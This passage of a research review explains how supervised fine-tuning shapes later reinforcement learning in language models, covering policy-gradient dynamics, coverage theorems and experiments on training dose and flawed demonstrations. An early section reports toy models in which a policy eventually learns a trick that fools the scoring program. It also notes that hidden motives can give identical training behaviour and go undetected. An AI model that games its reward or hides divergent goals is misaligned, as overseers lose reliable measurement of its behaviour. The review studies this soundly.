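The change in an answer's score is therefore proportional to its advantage over the average reward multiplied by its probability under the current policy, so a common answer can gain more than a better but rarer one. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 10%, a nearly-best answer earns 0.9 and has 80%, and a useless one earns 0 and has 10%. The average reward is 0.82. With a learning rate of 1, one step raises the best answer's score by 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 and the nearly-best answer's by 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064. The average reward rises to 0.83, but the probability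 of the best answer falls from 10% to 9.7%.

The group Geodesic studies how earlier training shapes the outcome of RL. Its July 2026 post, *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, explores this equation with three possible actions. In the first case, two actions earn the same high reward. The difference between their scores then grows at a rate of (*π*<sub>1</sub> − *π*<sub>2</sub>)(*r* − *r̄*), which is positive whenever the first action starts out more likely. The policy therefore increasingly favours that action, even though both earn the same reward. If the two start out equally likely, chance determines which one the policy comes to favour. In simulations with small batches and a high learning rate, a few lucky early samples were enough to commit the policy to one of them.

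In the second case, an honest solution succeeds on 80% of tasks and a trick that fools the scoring program succeeds on all of them. If the starting policy uses the trick rarely enough, it learns the honest solution first. This only delays the trick, because in this model the policy eventually learns whichever behavior earns the highest reward.

In the third case, which concerns motives, two patterns of thought produce the same behaviour on the training tasks but different behaviour elsewhere. Both earn the same reward, so their starting proportions determine which one becomes dominant, and no measurement on the training tasks can show which one did.

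Geodesic says its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. Barzdukas and colleagues prove a similar result for a policy that mixes several fixed behaviours. Under continued RL, the lower-reward behaviours vanish, and any initial lead among the best ones grows. They also give a constructed example in a real language model, which learned two behaviours through SFT. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. After RL on questions labelled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the underlying questions were the same. RL had selected Alice's behaviour as a whole, including the refusals on B.

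This affects whether RL will clean up flawed demonstrations. A needless detour doesn't lower the reward if the final answer is right, so correct solutions with and without a detour are like the two equally good actions. RL will tend to remove the detour if few successful attempts contain it, and make it more common if most do. The outcome could therefore be quite different depending on whether more or less than half of the demonstrations are flawed.

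### The best policy under a penalty for leaving the start

Many RL recipes subtract a penalty as the policy moves away from where it began. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, the average of log(*π*/*π*<sub>0</sub>) over the new policy's answers, where *π*<sub>0</sub> is the starting policy. For one prompt, the recipe maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

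where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to one, which brings in a constant *λ*. Setting the slope for each answer to zero gives *r*(*y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*)/*π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*)) − *β* − *λ* = 0, and solving for *π*(*y*) gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

with *Z* chosen so that the total is one. The ideal result is the starting policy, reweighted by reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, its final probability depends on its starting probability like this:

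| Starting probability | Final, *β* = 0.2 | Final, *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 96% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.000015% | 0.002% |

Reward can multiply an answer's odds by at most *e*<sup>1/*β*</sup>, about 22,000 when *β* is 0.1. An answer that starts with zero probability keeps zero probability. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but an answer can easily become so improbable that the difference doesn't matter.

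A penalised policy that reaches its optimum keeps the starting ratio between any two answers with equal rewards, so it would preserve the share of needless detours among its correct answers. Without the penalty, the gradient widens any gap between the two answers' probabilities. Neither version specifically favours the cleaner answer unless the reward does. Many GRPO experiments use no penalty, so what the policy can learn is limited by what it happens to sample, not by the formula.

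### Theorems about coverage

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) asked whether a better algorithm could avoid that limit. They measure coverage by dividing the ideal policy's probability for each answer by the starting policy's and taking the largest ratio, so a high value means poor coverage. In the table's example of a 1-in-1,000 answer with *β* = 0.1, this ratio is about 960, which is roughly how many answers the starting policy must generate to find the good one.

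Foster and colleagues' theorem concerns a prompt with one hidden good answer. Unless the algorithm gets scores for at least an eighth of all possible answers, which is infeasible for long texts, the number of answers it must generate grows in proportion to the coverage ratio, up to very large caps. An algorithm could instead search for parameter settings that make the good answer likely, but the work grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Their exploration algorithm needs relatively few scores even when coverage is poor, but it still has to generate as many answers. The proof covers the worst case for a simplified model in which only the last layer learns.

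In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) reach a similar result for methods closer to ordinary RL. If the starting model gives the correct response a probability of *α*, the number of scored attempts needed grows in proportion to 1/*α*. If the model does no better than guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. For example, a response of twenty steps with ten options each has 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences. If the reward instead checks each step as the model writes it, the number of attempts grows at worst in proportion to steps times options, which is 200 in this example. So the quality of the starting policy matters most when the reward depends only on the final answer, as in most of the experiments on imitation before RL.

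Imitation often produces good coverage. Chen and colleagues measure coverage by the share of demonstrated answers that the model makes at least *N* times rarer than the teacher did, so a smaller share means better coverage. They prove that this share can shrink quickly as the number of demonstrations grows, without the dependence on answer length that affects the ordinary loss. This result supports imitation, particularly with more distinct demonstrations, but it doesn't extend to more passes over the same ones. In their test on a graph-reasoning task, the distance between model and teacher kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, so choosing the model with the lowest loss could result in poorer coverage.

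They also come closest to a formal argument that flawed demonstrations are tolerable. If the teacher is right only 10% of the time on a task, a student that covers the teacher's answers well can still find correct ones by sampling more. Compared with the guarantee for a teacher that is always right, this one requires ten times as many samples and allows an error rate ten times as high.

Even good coverage at the start may not last. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a case in which the starting policy gives the best answer at least a one-in-six chance. Basic RL then drives that chance close to zero while the average reward steadily rises, and recovering takes exponentially many steps. As in the earlier example, a common, fairly good answer crowds out a rarer, better one, and this happens even with perfectly measured gradients.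 A penalty for leaving the starting policy doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow real improvement is too weak to protect the best answer before it has become very rare. Huang and colleagues show that periodically resetting the penalty's reference point to the current policy does work in their setting, because it allows a strong penalty and small, safe steps.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. With a single prompt and rewards of only 0 or 1, the average reward is the chance of a correct answer, so the two rise and fall together. The danger is greater with graded rewards, like the safety and helpfulness scores in the TARS recipe, and when progress on some prompts can lower the model's chance of success on others. In those settings, RL could still undo the benefit of a well-chosen starting policy.

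### Where the theory stops short of flawed demonstrations

Even a little entropy of the wrong kind does a lot of damage. If each token has a 1% chance of being a random error, a 400-token answer has only a 2% chance of containing none. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion* tested artificial spread by retraining the most heavily fine-tuned model with label smoothing, which moves a tenth of the target probability away from the demonstrated token and divides it evenly over the whole vocabulary. Before RL, the smoothed model's accuracy was 60%, against 19% without smoothing, but its best pass@10 during RL was only 0.21, against 0.53. This was a single run, but it fits the theory that only probability on answers that might succeed is useful.

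The theory also gives no reason to think that errors in demonstrations make correct answers more probable. If every demonstration for a prompt is wrong, SFT moves the policy toward those wrong answers and away from any correct one. If only some are wrong, they still lower the share of correct answers among those the policy learns to imitate.

A flawed demonstration could still help if it contains something useful, such as a correct first half or a mistake that the writer notices and repairs. Most of the theorems can't represent this, because they treat an answer as one unit that either succeeds or fails. The results on step-by-step rewards suggest that good individual steps are valuable, and in the puzzle experiments a skill spread to problems where the model had never tried it. But no theorem here shows that a wrong answer can raise the chance of success on a prompt where that chance was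 zero. Chen and colleagues add that the minimal conditions for RL to succeed are unknown, since their proof that coverage is necessary applies to picking the best of many samples, not to RL.

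## Experiments on how long and how hard to imitate

In theory, repeated imitation narrows a policy, but we can't tell from the theory how many passes it takes to harm a real model, or whether RL undoes the harm. Researchers can test both by training one model on one set of demonstrations, saving copies along the way, and running the same RL from each copy.

### Five copies of one model

Siddharth Aphale and Kelly Liu of Stanford used this design in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small coding model, on solutions to 5,000 programming problems, then ran 400 steps of GRPO from each of five copies. They did this with three random seeds. Every 50 steps, they measured each model's pass@10 on the same 40 problems.

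| Epochs of SFT | Entropy before RL (nats) | Pass@1 before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |

A developer who chose the copy with the best score before RL would have chosen the worst starting policy of the five.

Aphale and Liu also ran an evaluation on the same 40 problems with 128 attempts per problem instead of 20, and the effect looked much smaller.

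| Epochs of SFT | Pass@10 before RL | Pass@10 after RL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.663 | 0.597 | −0.067 |
| 1.9 | 0.660 | 0.643 | −0.017 |
| 2.9 | 0.655 | 0.594 | −0.061 |
| 3.8 | 0.675 | 0.566 | −0.110 |
| 5.8 | 0.700 | 0.553 | −0.148 |

Every copy finished RL with a lower pass@10 than it started with. That alone doesn't mean RL failed, because RL often raises pass@1 while reducing variety, and the one-epoch copy's pass@1 roughly doubled during training. The longest-trained copy still came last, but the gap between it and the one-epoch copy shrank from 0.325 to 0.044, or less than two problems on a 40-problem test. The copy trained for 1.9 epochs now scored highest.

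The longest-trained copy scored 0.553 in the larger evaluation but never averaged above 0.481 during training. The number of attempts shouldn't explain this gap, because more attempts make an estimate of pass@10 steadier without pushing it in one direction. Taking the highest of several tests during training can't explain the lower score either, since that can only raise it. Something else must differ between the two evaluations. Both support the conclusion that 5.8 epochs was too many for this model, but how much the extra training hurt is uncertain.

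On a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the effect disappeared. After RL, the copies trained with 1.0, 1.9, 3.8 and 5.8 epochs of SFT had pass@10 scores of 0.841, 0.884, 0.870 and 0.875, respectively. RL improved all four slightly, and the copy with the least SFT scored lowest.

Aphale and Liu attribute the difference to how often each model succeeds. With groups of eight attempts, most groups no longer contain both successes and failures when the success rate is below about 8%. At the start of RL, the DeepSeek model solved 35–41% of problems per attempt and the Qwen model solved 15–19%. In one run, the longest-trained copy of the Qwen model had dropped to 2% by step 200.

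This explains why a model at 2% would struggle to recover, but not how it fell that low. At 18.7%, most groups should still have been mixed, and a group with no signal leaves the policy roughly unchanged. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum in the optimiser and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, degraded the model further, but they didn't test this. The copy partly recovered by the end of training, so it must have had some signal.

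The evidence that low entropy caused the damage is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers. The copy trained for 3.8 epochs had slightly higher entropy than those trained for 1.9 and 2.9 epochs but did worse than both during RL. Entropy at the first token may also not reflect what happens later in the answer. Aphale and Liu propose treating entropy below 0.18 nats as a warning sign, but this rule flags the 1.9-epoch copy, which was the best of the five in their larger evaluation.

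Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy during RL lowered the highest pass@10 of both copies tested, from 0.824 to 0.684 for the copy given one epoch of SFT and from 0.527 to 0.461 for the copy given 5.8 epochs. Each result comes from a single run at a single penalty strength. The study varied the length of SFT but kept its learning rate at 0.00001, so it did not test how hard to imitate.

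### Scores after SFT and scores after RL

Kang and colleagues ran a much larger study, training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and using over a million GPU hours. They averaged scores over seven mathematics benchmarks. For Llama3-8B, a linear fit to the scores after SFT explained 43% of the variation in scores after RL. Models that scored higher after SFT tended to score higher after RL, but the relationship was too weak to pick the best starting policy.

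Extra epochs were one reason that higher scores after SFT did not always lead to higher scores after RL. Mistral-NeMo-12B's SFT score kept rising for four epochs, but its score after RL levelled off after two. Repeating the data for eight epochs instead of two gave better scores after SFT but visibly worse ones after RL. SFT raised Qwen3-4B's score well above the original model's, but its score after RL fell as the number of epochs increased. The choice of examples also mattered. SFT on the longest examples in the same dataset, or on an equal mix of the longest and shortest, improved the model's score after RL.

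Kang and colleagues also found evidence against making SFT as light as possible. In most of their experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL. Both options take the same number of training steps, so the result shows that repeating an example can help more than adding a new one, but not that more training is better. Developers with plenty of data often train for a single epoch, and this evidence suggests they are getting worse results than they could.

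Repetition stops helping after a point, though. In another comparison, Llama3-8B models trained on fewer examples, with more epochs or a higher learning rate, scored about 5% higher on a mathematics test before RL than models trained on more examples without repetition, but about 6% lower after RL. Together, these comparisons suggest that a couple of passes over the data work better than a single pass or heavy repetition.

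Because the score after SFT is an unreliable guide to performance after RL, Kang and colleagues looked for better predictors. They tested the model's loss on demonstrations held out of training, and pass@64. With enough epochs, the held-out loss rises because the model is fitting the particular demonstrations it has seen, even while its benchmark accuracy is still improving. For each measure, they calculated how closely its ranking of the models matched their ranking by performance after RL, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

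| Predictor, measured after SFT | Llama3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Loss on held-out demonstrations | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

These are big improvements, but they come from only 16 SFT set-ups for Llama and 10 for Mistral. Predicting a model's final score was harder than predicting the order in which models would rank. On Mistral, pass@64 explained 57% of the variation in final scores, with an error of plus or minus 32 points. Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of these tests because its models' final scores were so close, so the predictors are untested on the family where SFT helped least. Held-out loss can also be used only to compare different amounts of training on the same dataset.

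Pass@64 would have been a poor predictor of how well RL worked on Aphale and Liu's five copies of the model. It fell only from 0.932 to 0.897 across the copies, while the highest pass@10 during RL fell by 40%. Nearly all the problems stayed solvable in 64 attempts, but how often the model solved them in the eight attempts that GRPO uses changed.

### The learning rate, and damage outside the training data

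Few experiments isolate the effect of how hard a model imitates. The heaviest run in the TARS safety study raised both the learning rate and the number of epochs, so their effects can't be separated. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) separates them better, though it compares SFT and RL as alternatives rather than running one after the other. SFT usually needed a high learning rate to do well on the target task, and it often caused severe forgetting on other tasks. With a lower rate, the model forgot less but never reached the same performance on the target task, even with more epochs.

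"Light" SFT can mean a low learning rate or few training steps, and in real networks the two don't seem to be interchangeable. They were in the simplified mathematics, where the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps determined how far the policy narrowed. In practice, a low rate protects the model's existing knowledge but may leave it unable to do the new task at all. This may have happened to the model with the lightest SFT in the TARS study.

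SFT also does some damage that a developer would miss by testing only on familiar problems. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) found that performance on problems unlike the training data peaks early in SFT and then declines. *Light-IF* (2025), a study of models that follow complicated instructions, found that SFT lowered entropy on samples the model had never trained on, as well as on the demonstrations, and that this hurt the RL that followed.

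*Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025), which trained models to analyse data with software tools, found that RL improved a model less the more epochs of SFT came before it. This is weaker evidence for light SFT than it seems, because a model that starts RL with a higher score has less left to gain. The smaller improvement counts against long SFT only if the final score is also lower.

### Stopping earlier, or imitating selectively

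One remedy is to keep ordinary SFT but stop at a better time. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* that a model can drift too far from its original behaviour before it shows any ordinary overfitting. If so, held-out loss, which worked well for Kang and colleagues, would show the problem too late.

Li and colleagues recommend tracking how varied a model's answers are instead. They use entropy and self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the answers share. On mathematics problems, models whose SFT stopped when their answers were most varied did better after RL than models whose SFT stopped when their accuracy was highest. Variety can peak partway through SFT because training on unfamiliar demonstrations can spread the probabilities out at first, as in the earlier three-token example.

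Their own method, Adaptive Early-Stop Loss, makes the same trade-off for individual tokens and short stretches of text within the demonstrations, rather than stopping all training at once. It balances learning new patterns against staying close to the model's original distribution. In their tests, it led to better results after RL than existing SFT methods, including those designed to prepare models for RL.

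In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask which parts of a demonstration are worth imitating. They had Qwen3-8B write about 100,000 correct solutions to logic puzzles, then trained other models on these solutions with many versions of the SFT loss. Models trained for one epoch by default, so the versions differed in what they emphasised, not in training length. The models' ranking after SFT often changed after RL.

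One of the reversals fits poorly with the idea that gentle imitation is good in itself. One version of the loss trained only on tokens to which the model already assigned fairly high probability, which is about as gentle as imitation gets. On Qwen3-1.7B, it produced the best score after SFT and the worst after RL, below even ordinary SFT. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also found that pass@k at large *k* did not always predict the final order, which is another reason to be cautious about that predictor.

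Their own method, PEAR, multiplies the loss on each token by a weight that depends on what comes next in the demonstration:

$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x,\,y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x,\,y_{<j})}$$

Here *π<sub>θ</sub>* is the student, *π<sub>β</sub>* is the model that wrote the demonstration, *T* is the demonstration's length and *γ* is a discount just below 1. Suppose the teacher takes a step and then writes two more tokens, to which it gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If the student would give those tokens only 0.3 and 0.2, the weight on the step is about 0.06/0.72, or 0.08. The rationale is that teaching the student to begin something it won't continue is of little use, because during RL it would take the step and then continue in a way that the demonstration never covered.

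In practice, Zhang, Xu and colleagues keep each token's ratio between about 0.92 and 1.35, because a product of thousands of unrestricted ratios would vary wildly. With these limits, the two surprising tokens above would lower the weight only to 0.85, and only a long stretch of unlikely text can bring a token's weight close to zero. Taking later tokens into account seems to matter, since a version that weighted each token only by its own ratio did worse than ordinary SFT on three of four Qwen3 models in the mathematics tests.

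The researchers also tried RL on a different collection of puzzles, called Enigmata, and this time included models that skipped SFT.

| Model | RL without SFT | Ordinary SFT, then RL | PEAR, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

PEAR beat ordinary SFT on all four models. But ordinary SFT was also far better than no SFT, and that difference, between the first two columns, was usually the larger one.

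On mathematics, PEAR raised average accuracy after RL by four to six percentage points on three models and by 25 points on a fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. The fourth model reached only 14% with ordinary SFT and RL, while a mathematics model of the same size without DeepSeek's reasoning training reached 28%. Ordinary SFT seems to have badly damaged an already capable model, so the 25-point gain is suspect because part of it comes from avoiding that damage. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute the large gain to the unusually large mismatch between this model and the demonstrations, which is compatible with this explanation.

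PEAR's models changed least during RL because most of the change had already happened during SFT. When the researchers added a penalty to ordinary SFT to keep models closer to the original, a stronger penalty could make the direction of the SFT updates less similar to that of the later RL updates. So staying close to the original model was not what made a good starting policy here, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the dose claim, that less movement is better.

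Other methods also limit how strongly the model imitates the demonstrations. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* attributes most of the loss of prior knowledge to tokens that are unlikely under the original model, and limits their influence. But the version of the training loss that ignored these tokens completely did worst on Qwen3-1.7B. The two results are compatible if unlikely tokens cause most of the damage but also contain most of what the model has to learn.

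Another approach is to add entropy during SFT. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a term that raised entropy uniformly across tokens, but pass@32 did not increase. SFT doesn't score the model's own attempts, so it provides no signal to separate promising alternatives from noise. Chen and colleagues (2026) had better results raising entropy selectively. Their method, SED-SFT, improved average scores after RL by 2.06 points on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.20 points on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These gains are useful but too small to suggest that lost entropy is ruining most training runs.

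*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests a form of SFT designed to keep the policy from moving too far at once. Models trained this way started RL with higher entropy and improved slowly at first, but eventually overtook models from ordinary SFT, which would have looked better if the RL had been shorter.

### The case for stronger imitation

The best evidence for heavy imitation before RL comes from Nvidia. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with heavy SFT followed by several stages of RL. Their largest dataset had 2.2 million answers to 383,000 mathematics and coding problems. Accuracy rose through the fifth epoch and levelled off between the fifth and sixth.

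Some overfitting may help with long answers. During supervised fine-tuning, a model always continues from the demonstration's text, but at test time it continues from its own, so small mistakes build up. A model that has learned the demonstrations more firmly may make fewer mistakes.

Liu and colleagues then ran the same RL on mathematics problems, starting from different SFT models. A stronger SFT model began 6.6 points ahead of a weaker one on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, and finished 1.6 points ahead. Two SFT models with similar starting scores also finished close together. RL raised the final model's score from 62.0% to 72.6% on AIME 2024 and from 48.4% to 64.8% on AIME 2025, so it could still add a lot after heavy SFT.

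This is good evidence that the score after SFT is meaningful, but it doesn't test heavy SFT against light SFT. The weaker and stronger models learned from different datasets, and the stronger one saw many more answers. Liu and colleagues did not run RL from one-epoch and five-epoch copies trained on the same data. The final lead is also small. They estimate that randomness in sampling answers gives an AIME 2024 score a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1 point, not counting variation between training runs.

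Their experiment on sampling temperature may be more important for this question. Temperature, *τ*, is a setting that spreads out or sharpens the model's probabilities when it writes, without changing its parameters:

$$\pi_\tau(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its unmodified probabilities. If a policy gives three options probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, raising the temperature to 1.5 changes these to about 91%, 4% and 4%, and roughly triples the entropy, from 0.11 to 0.35 nats. Lowering the temperature below 1 makes the distribution narrower. A developer can therefore partly make up for a narrow starting policy by sampling at a higher temperature.

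Liu and colleagues ran one stage of RL at three temperatures, starting each run from the same SFT model. Before this stage, the model scored 62.0% and 48.4%.

| Temperature during RL | Entropy at the start (nats) | AIME 2024 after RL | AIME 2025 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 0.15 | 64.6% | 52.4% |
| 0.85 | about 0.26 | 67.6% | 56.8% |
| 1.0 | about 0.4 | 65.3% | 56.7% |

At a temperature of 0.6, the model explored too little. At 1.0, its attempts were worse at first, and RL reduced its entropy as a result. Liu and colleagues recommend a temperature that keeps the temperature-adjusted entropy around 0.3 nats. Temperature changed the AIME 2024 result by three points, almost twice the final gap between the weaker and stronger SFT models.

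The second opposing case is about tasks that a model can hardly do. In *G1*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 50 kinds of problem about graphs, which are networks of points and connections. The problems ranged in difficulty from counting the points to finding a path that visits every point exactly once. The demonstrations were about 4,500 reasoning traces from a larger model, all with correct answers.

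A 3-billion-parameter model reached 59.8% accuracy with this SFT followed by RL, compared with 50.1% with RL alone. SFT helped at every level of difficulty, and the relative improvement was larger on harder problems. On the hardest group, SFT raised accuracy only from 1.3% to 4.6% before RL began, but that would give RL more mixed groups to learn from. With groups of eight, their share would rise from at most 10% to at most 31%.

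The SFT also lowered the model's score on MATH, a general mathematics test, from 62.2% to 56.0%. RL on graph problems alone then raised it to 61.8%, so at least some of the damage from a short SFT stage was easy to repair.

Guo and colleagues compared SFT on only about a hundred examples per task with no SFT. Their results support a short period of imitation over none, which doesn't conflict with the finding that six epochs can be worse than one.

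### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in what each model could already do. When a model almost never succeeds, as with the graph and Enigmata puzzles, SFT supplies the first successes for RL to reinforce, and this easily outweighs a loss of variety. Qwen3-4B could learn mathematics well from RL alone, so most kinds of SFT were more likely to hurt it than help. The effect is less clear for models in between. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved so few problems that it depended on a small number of successes, and long SFT hurt it but barely affected the stronger DeepSeek coder. The weak models that most need imitation may therefore also be the ones most easily harmed by repetition.

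The number of epochs is also a poor measure of how much variety a model loses. The longest run by Aphale and Liu covered 5,000 problems 5.8 times, or about 29,000 examples. Five epochs of Nvidia's largest dataset come to 11 million examples, nearly 400 times as many, yet that model still had plenty of entropy when RL began. The two studies measure entropy differently, so only the broad contrast is reliable. Nvidia's dataset contained several different answers to each problem, so the model probably learned to spread its probability over them instead of settling on one. Training heavily on a large, varied dataset may therefore have the opposite effect from repeating a small one, even for the same number of epochs.

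Differences in the RL stage also affect these results. Aphale and Liu, like Kang and colleagues, sampled every model at a temperature of 1, which could disadvantage the narrowest policies more than a higher temperature would. A short RL stage can also exaggerate differences between starting policies. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model for hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. Once they had made RL stable, long training led to similar final performance whichever SFT stage it started from. Nvidia's shrinking gap also suggests this. If this holds generally, the choice of SFT dose mostly affects how much RL a developer needs, except where a model has lost a skill so completely that it never samples it during RL.

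A decisive experiment would vary the learning rate, the number of epochs and the number of distinct demonstrations independently, using one model for which the task is hard and one for which it is easy. It would use the best temperature for each starting policy, continue RL until scores stopped rising, and test on hundreds of problems instead of 40. If the heavily trained models caught up after these adjustments, most of the reported harm would have come from using the same RL settings for every model. If they stayed behind only when trained repeatedly on a small dataset, the advice should be to limit repetition rather than imitation itself. None of the studies does all of this, which would require separate RL runs for every combination.

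### Mixing demonstrations into RL

Some methods avoid the choice by continuing to use demonstrations during RL. In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe SFT as making broad, coarse changes to a policy and RL as making fine, selective ones. Their method combines the two in a single stage, so the model learns from demonstrations and its own attempts at the same time. It outperformed RL without SFT by 9.0% on five mathematics benchmarks and 10.9% on three non-mathematics benchmarks. Fu and colleagues also found that the demonstrations kept entropy more stable during training.

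That is the reverse of what happened with repeated SFT. A plausible reason is that when demonstrations are only part of the training signal, RL can keep rewarding successful alternatives that imitation alone would suppress. But a comparison with RL alone can't show that mixing demonstrations into RL beats a well-chosen SFT stage followed by RL.

The amount of imitation also matters when it is mixed into RL. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* adds the SFT loss to the RL loss with an adjustable weight. A large weight stabilized early training, but keeping it large caused entropy collapse, as the policy settled into the patterns of demonstrations that all came from one model. Reducing the weight over time kept entropy fairly high. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* that SFT can also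 overwrite what the model has just learned from RL, because it changes the model's parameters much more than RL does.

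## Experiments with wrong, roundabout and unreliable demonstrations

Other researchers have changed the content of the demonstrations rather than the dose, adding wrong answers, deliberate detours, and the errors that weak or hurried supervisors make. How much damage remains after RL depends on the kind of mistake and on whether it lowers the reward.

### Wrong answers with good habits

In the game Countdown, the player combines given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) used the game to study why RL helps some models much more than others. After the same RL training, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%. Before RL, Qwen already tended to check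 its results and to backtrack (give up on an approach that wasn't working and try another), while Llama rarely did either.

Gandhi and colleagues then taught Llama these habits through SFT. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 demonstrations that showed checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Llama trained for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, and after RL it matched Qwen. It did just as well when all the demonstrations ended in a wrong answer.

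Models trained on demonstrations with empty reasoning traces, or with traces of placeholder tokens as long as the real ones, stayed at about 30–35% after RL, no better than Llama without any SFT. So the gain didn't come from learning the answer format or from writing longer responses.

The errors in these demonstrations were fairly mild. A Countdown trace can compute 30 × 3 = 90, reject 90 as too high, try something else and end without a solution, all without containing a false statement. The wrong answer is also of little use on other puzzles, which have their own numbers and targets, and the reward penalises it directly. Five epochs is not especially light training, so weak imitation probably doesn't explain the lack of harm. But all of this evidence comes from one game in which answers are trivial to check.

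### Corrupting the reasoning itself

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, corrupted their demonstrations much more heavily. They worked with OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems with worked solutions. From 601 wrong attempts in an early RL run, they identified six common types of error, such as using the wrong operation or forgetting a step. A program then inserted one type of error into correct solutions and recalculated everything that followed. Alongside one clean dataset, they made 360 corrupted ones that varied in the type of error, its position, the share of corrupted solutions, and whether the reasoning, the answer or both were wrong.

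The scores below are pass@2 on GSM8K's test problems.

| Demonstrations | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Entirely corrupted GSM8K solutions (average) | 13.8% | about 60% |

RL repaired nearly all of the damage. After RL, no model trained on corrupted data scored more than 1.83 percentage points below the one trained on clean data, even though the worst had scored only about 0.04% after SFT.

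The recovery is surprising because RL needs some successes to reinforce. A pass@2 of 0.04% means about one attempt in 5,000 succeeds, so at most about 0.16% of groups of eight would be mixed. But Misra and colleagues ran RL for 40,000 steps, which at one group per step would give up to 64 mixed groups even if the model never improved. In the puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, about 35 were enough for an even chance of learning. The habit may also have been easy to undo. Attaching a wrong answer to correct reasoning did the most damage before RL, so the worst model may have been solving problems correctly and then writing a different number.

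Misra and colleagues found no correlation between scores after SFT and scores after RL, and concluded that good reasoning after SFT isn't needed. The first finding is weaker than it seems, because the average final score at every level of corruption was within half a point of the clean result, which left very little variation to predict. This finding doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, who found a moderate relationship among models whose final scores differed more.

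Misra and colleagues used an even simpler kind of demonstration, three-line traces that answer a single addition problem. In one version the answers were random. For example, one trace gives the sum of 655 and 115 as 26. After SFT on eight of these wrong traces, RL took the model to 69.3%, well above the result for thousands of correct GSM8K solutions. Eight traces with correct sums led to 60.9%.

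The advantage of eight wrong traces over eight correct ones is probably a fluke rather than evidence that errors help. Misra and colleagues tried sets of up to 256 three-line traces, and almost all of them, right or wrong, beat the full solutions. The best result with correct sums was 69.8%, slightly above the best with wrong ones. The difference between short and full demonstrations is more reliable, but it is confounded with the amount of training. Eight examples over four epochs make 32 training examples, against nearly 28,000 for the GSM8K solutions, so the result supports light SFT at least as much as it shows that content matters.

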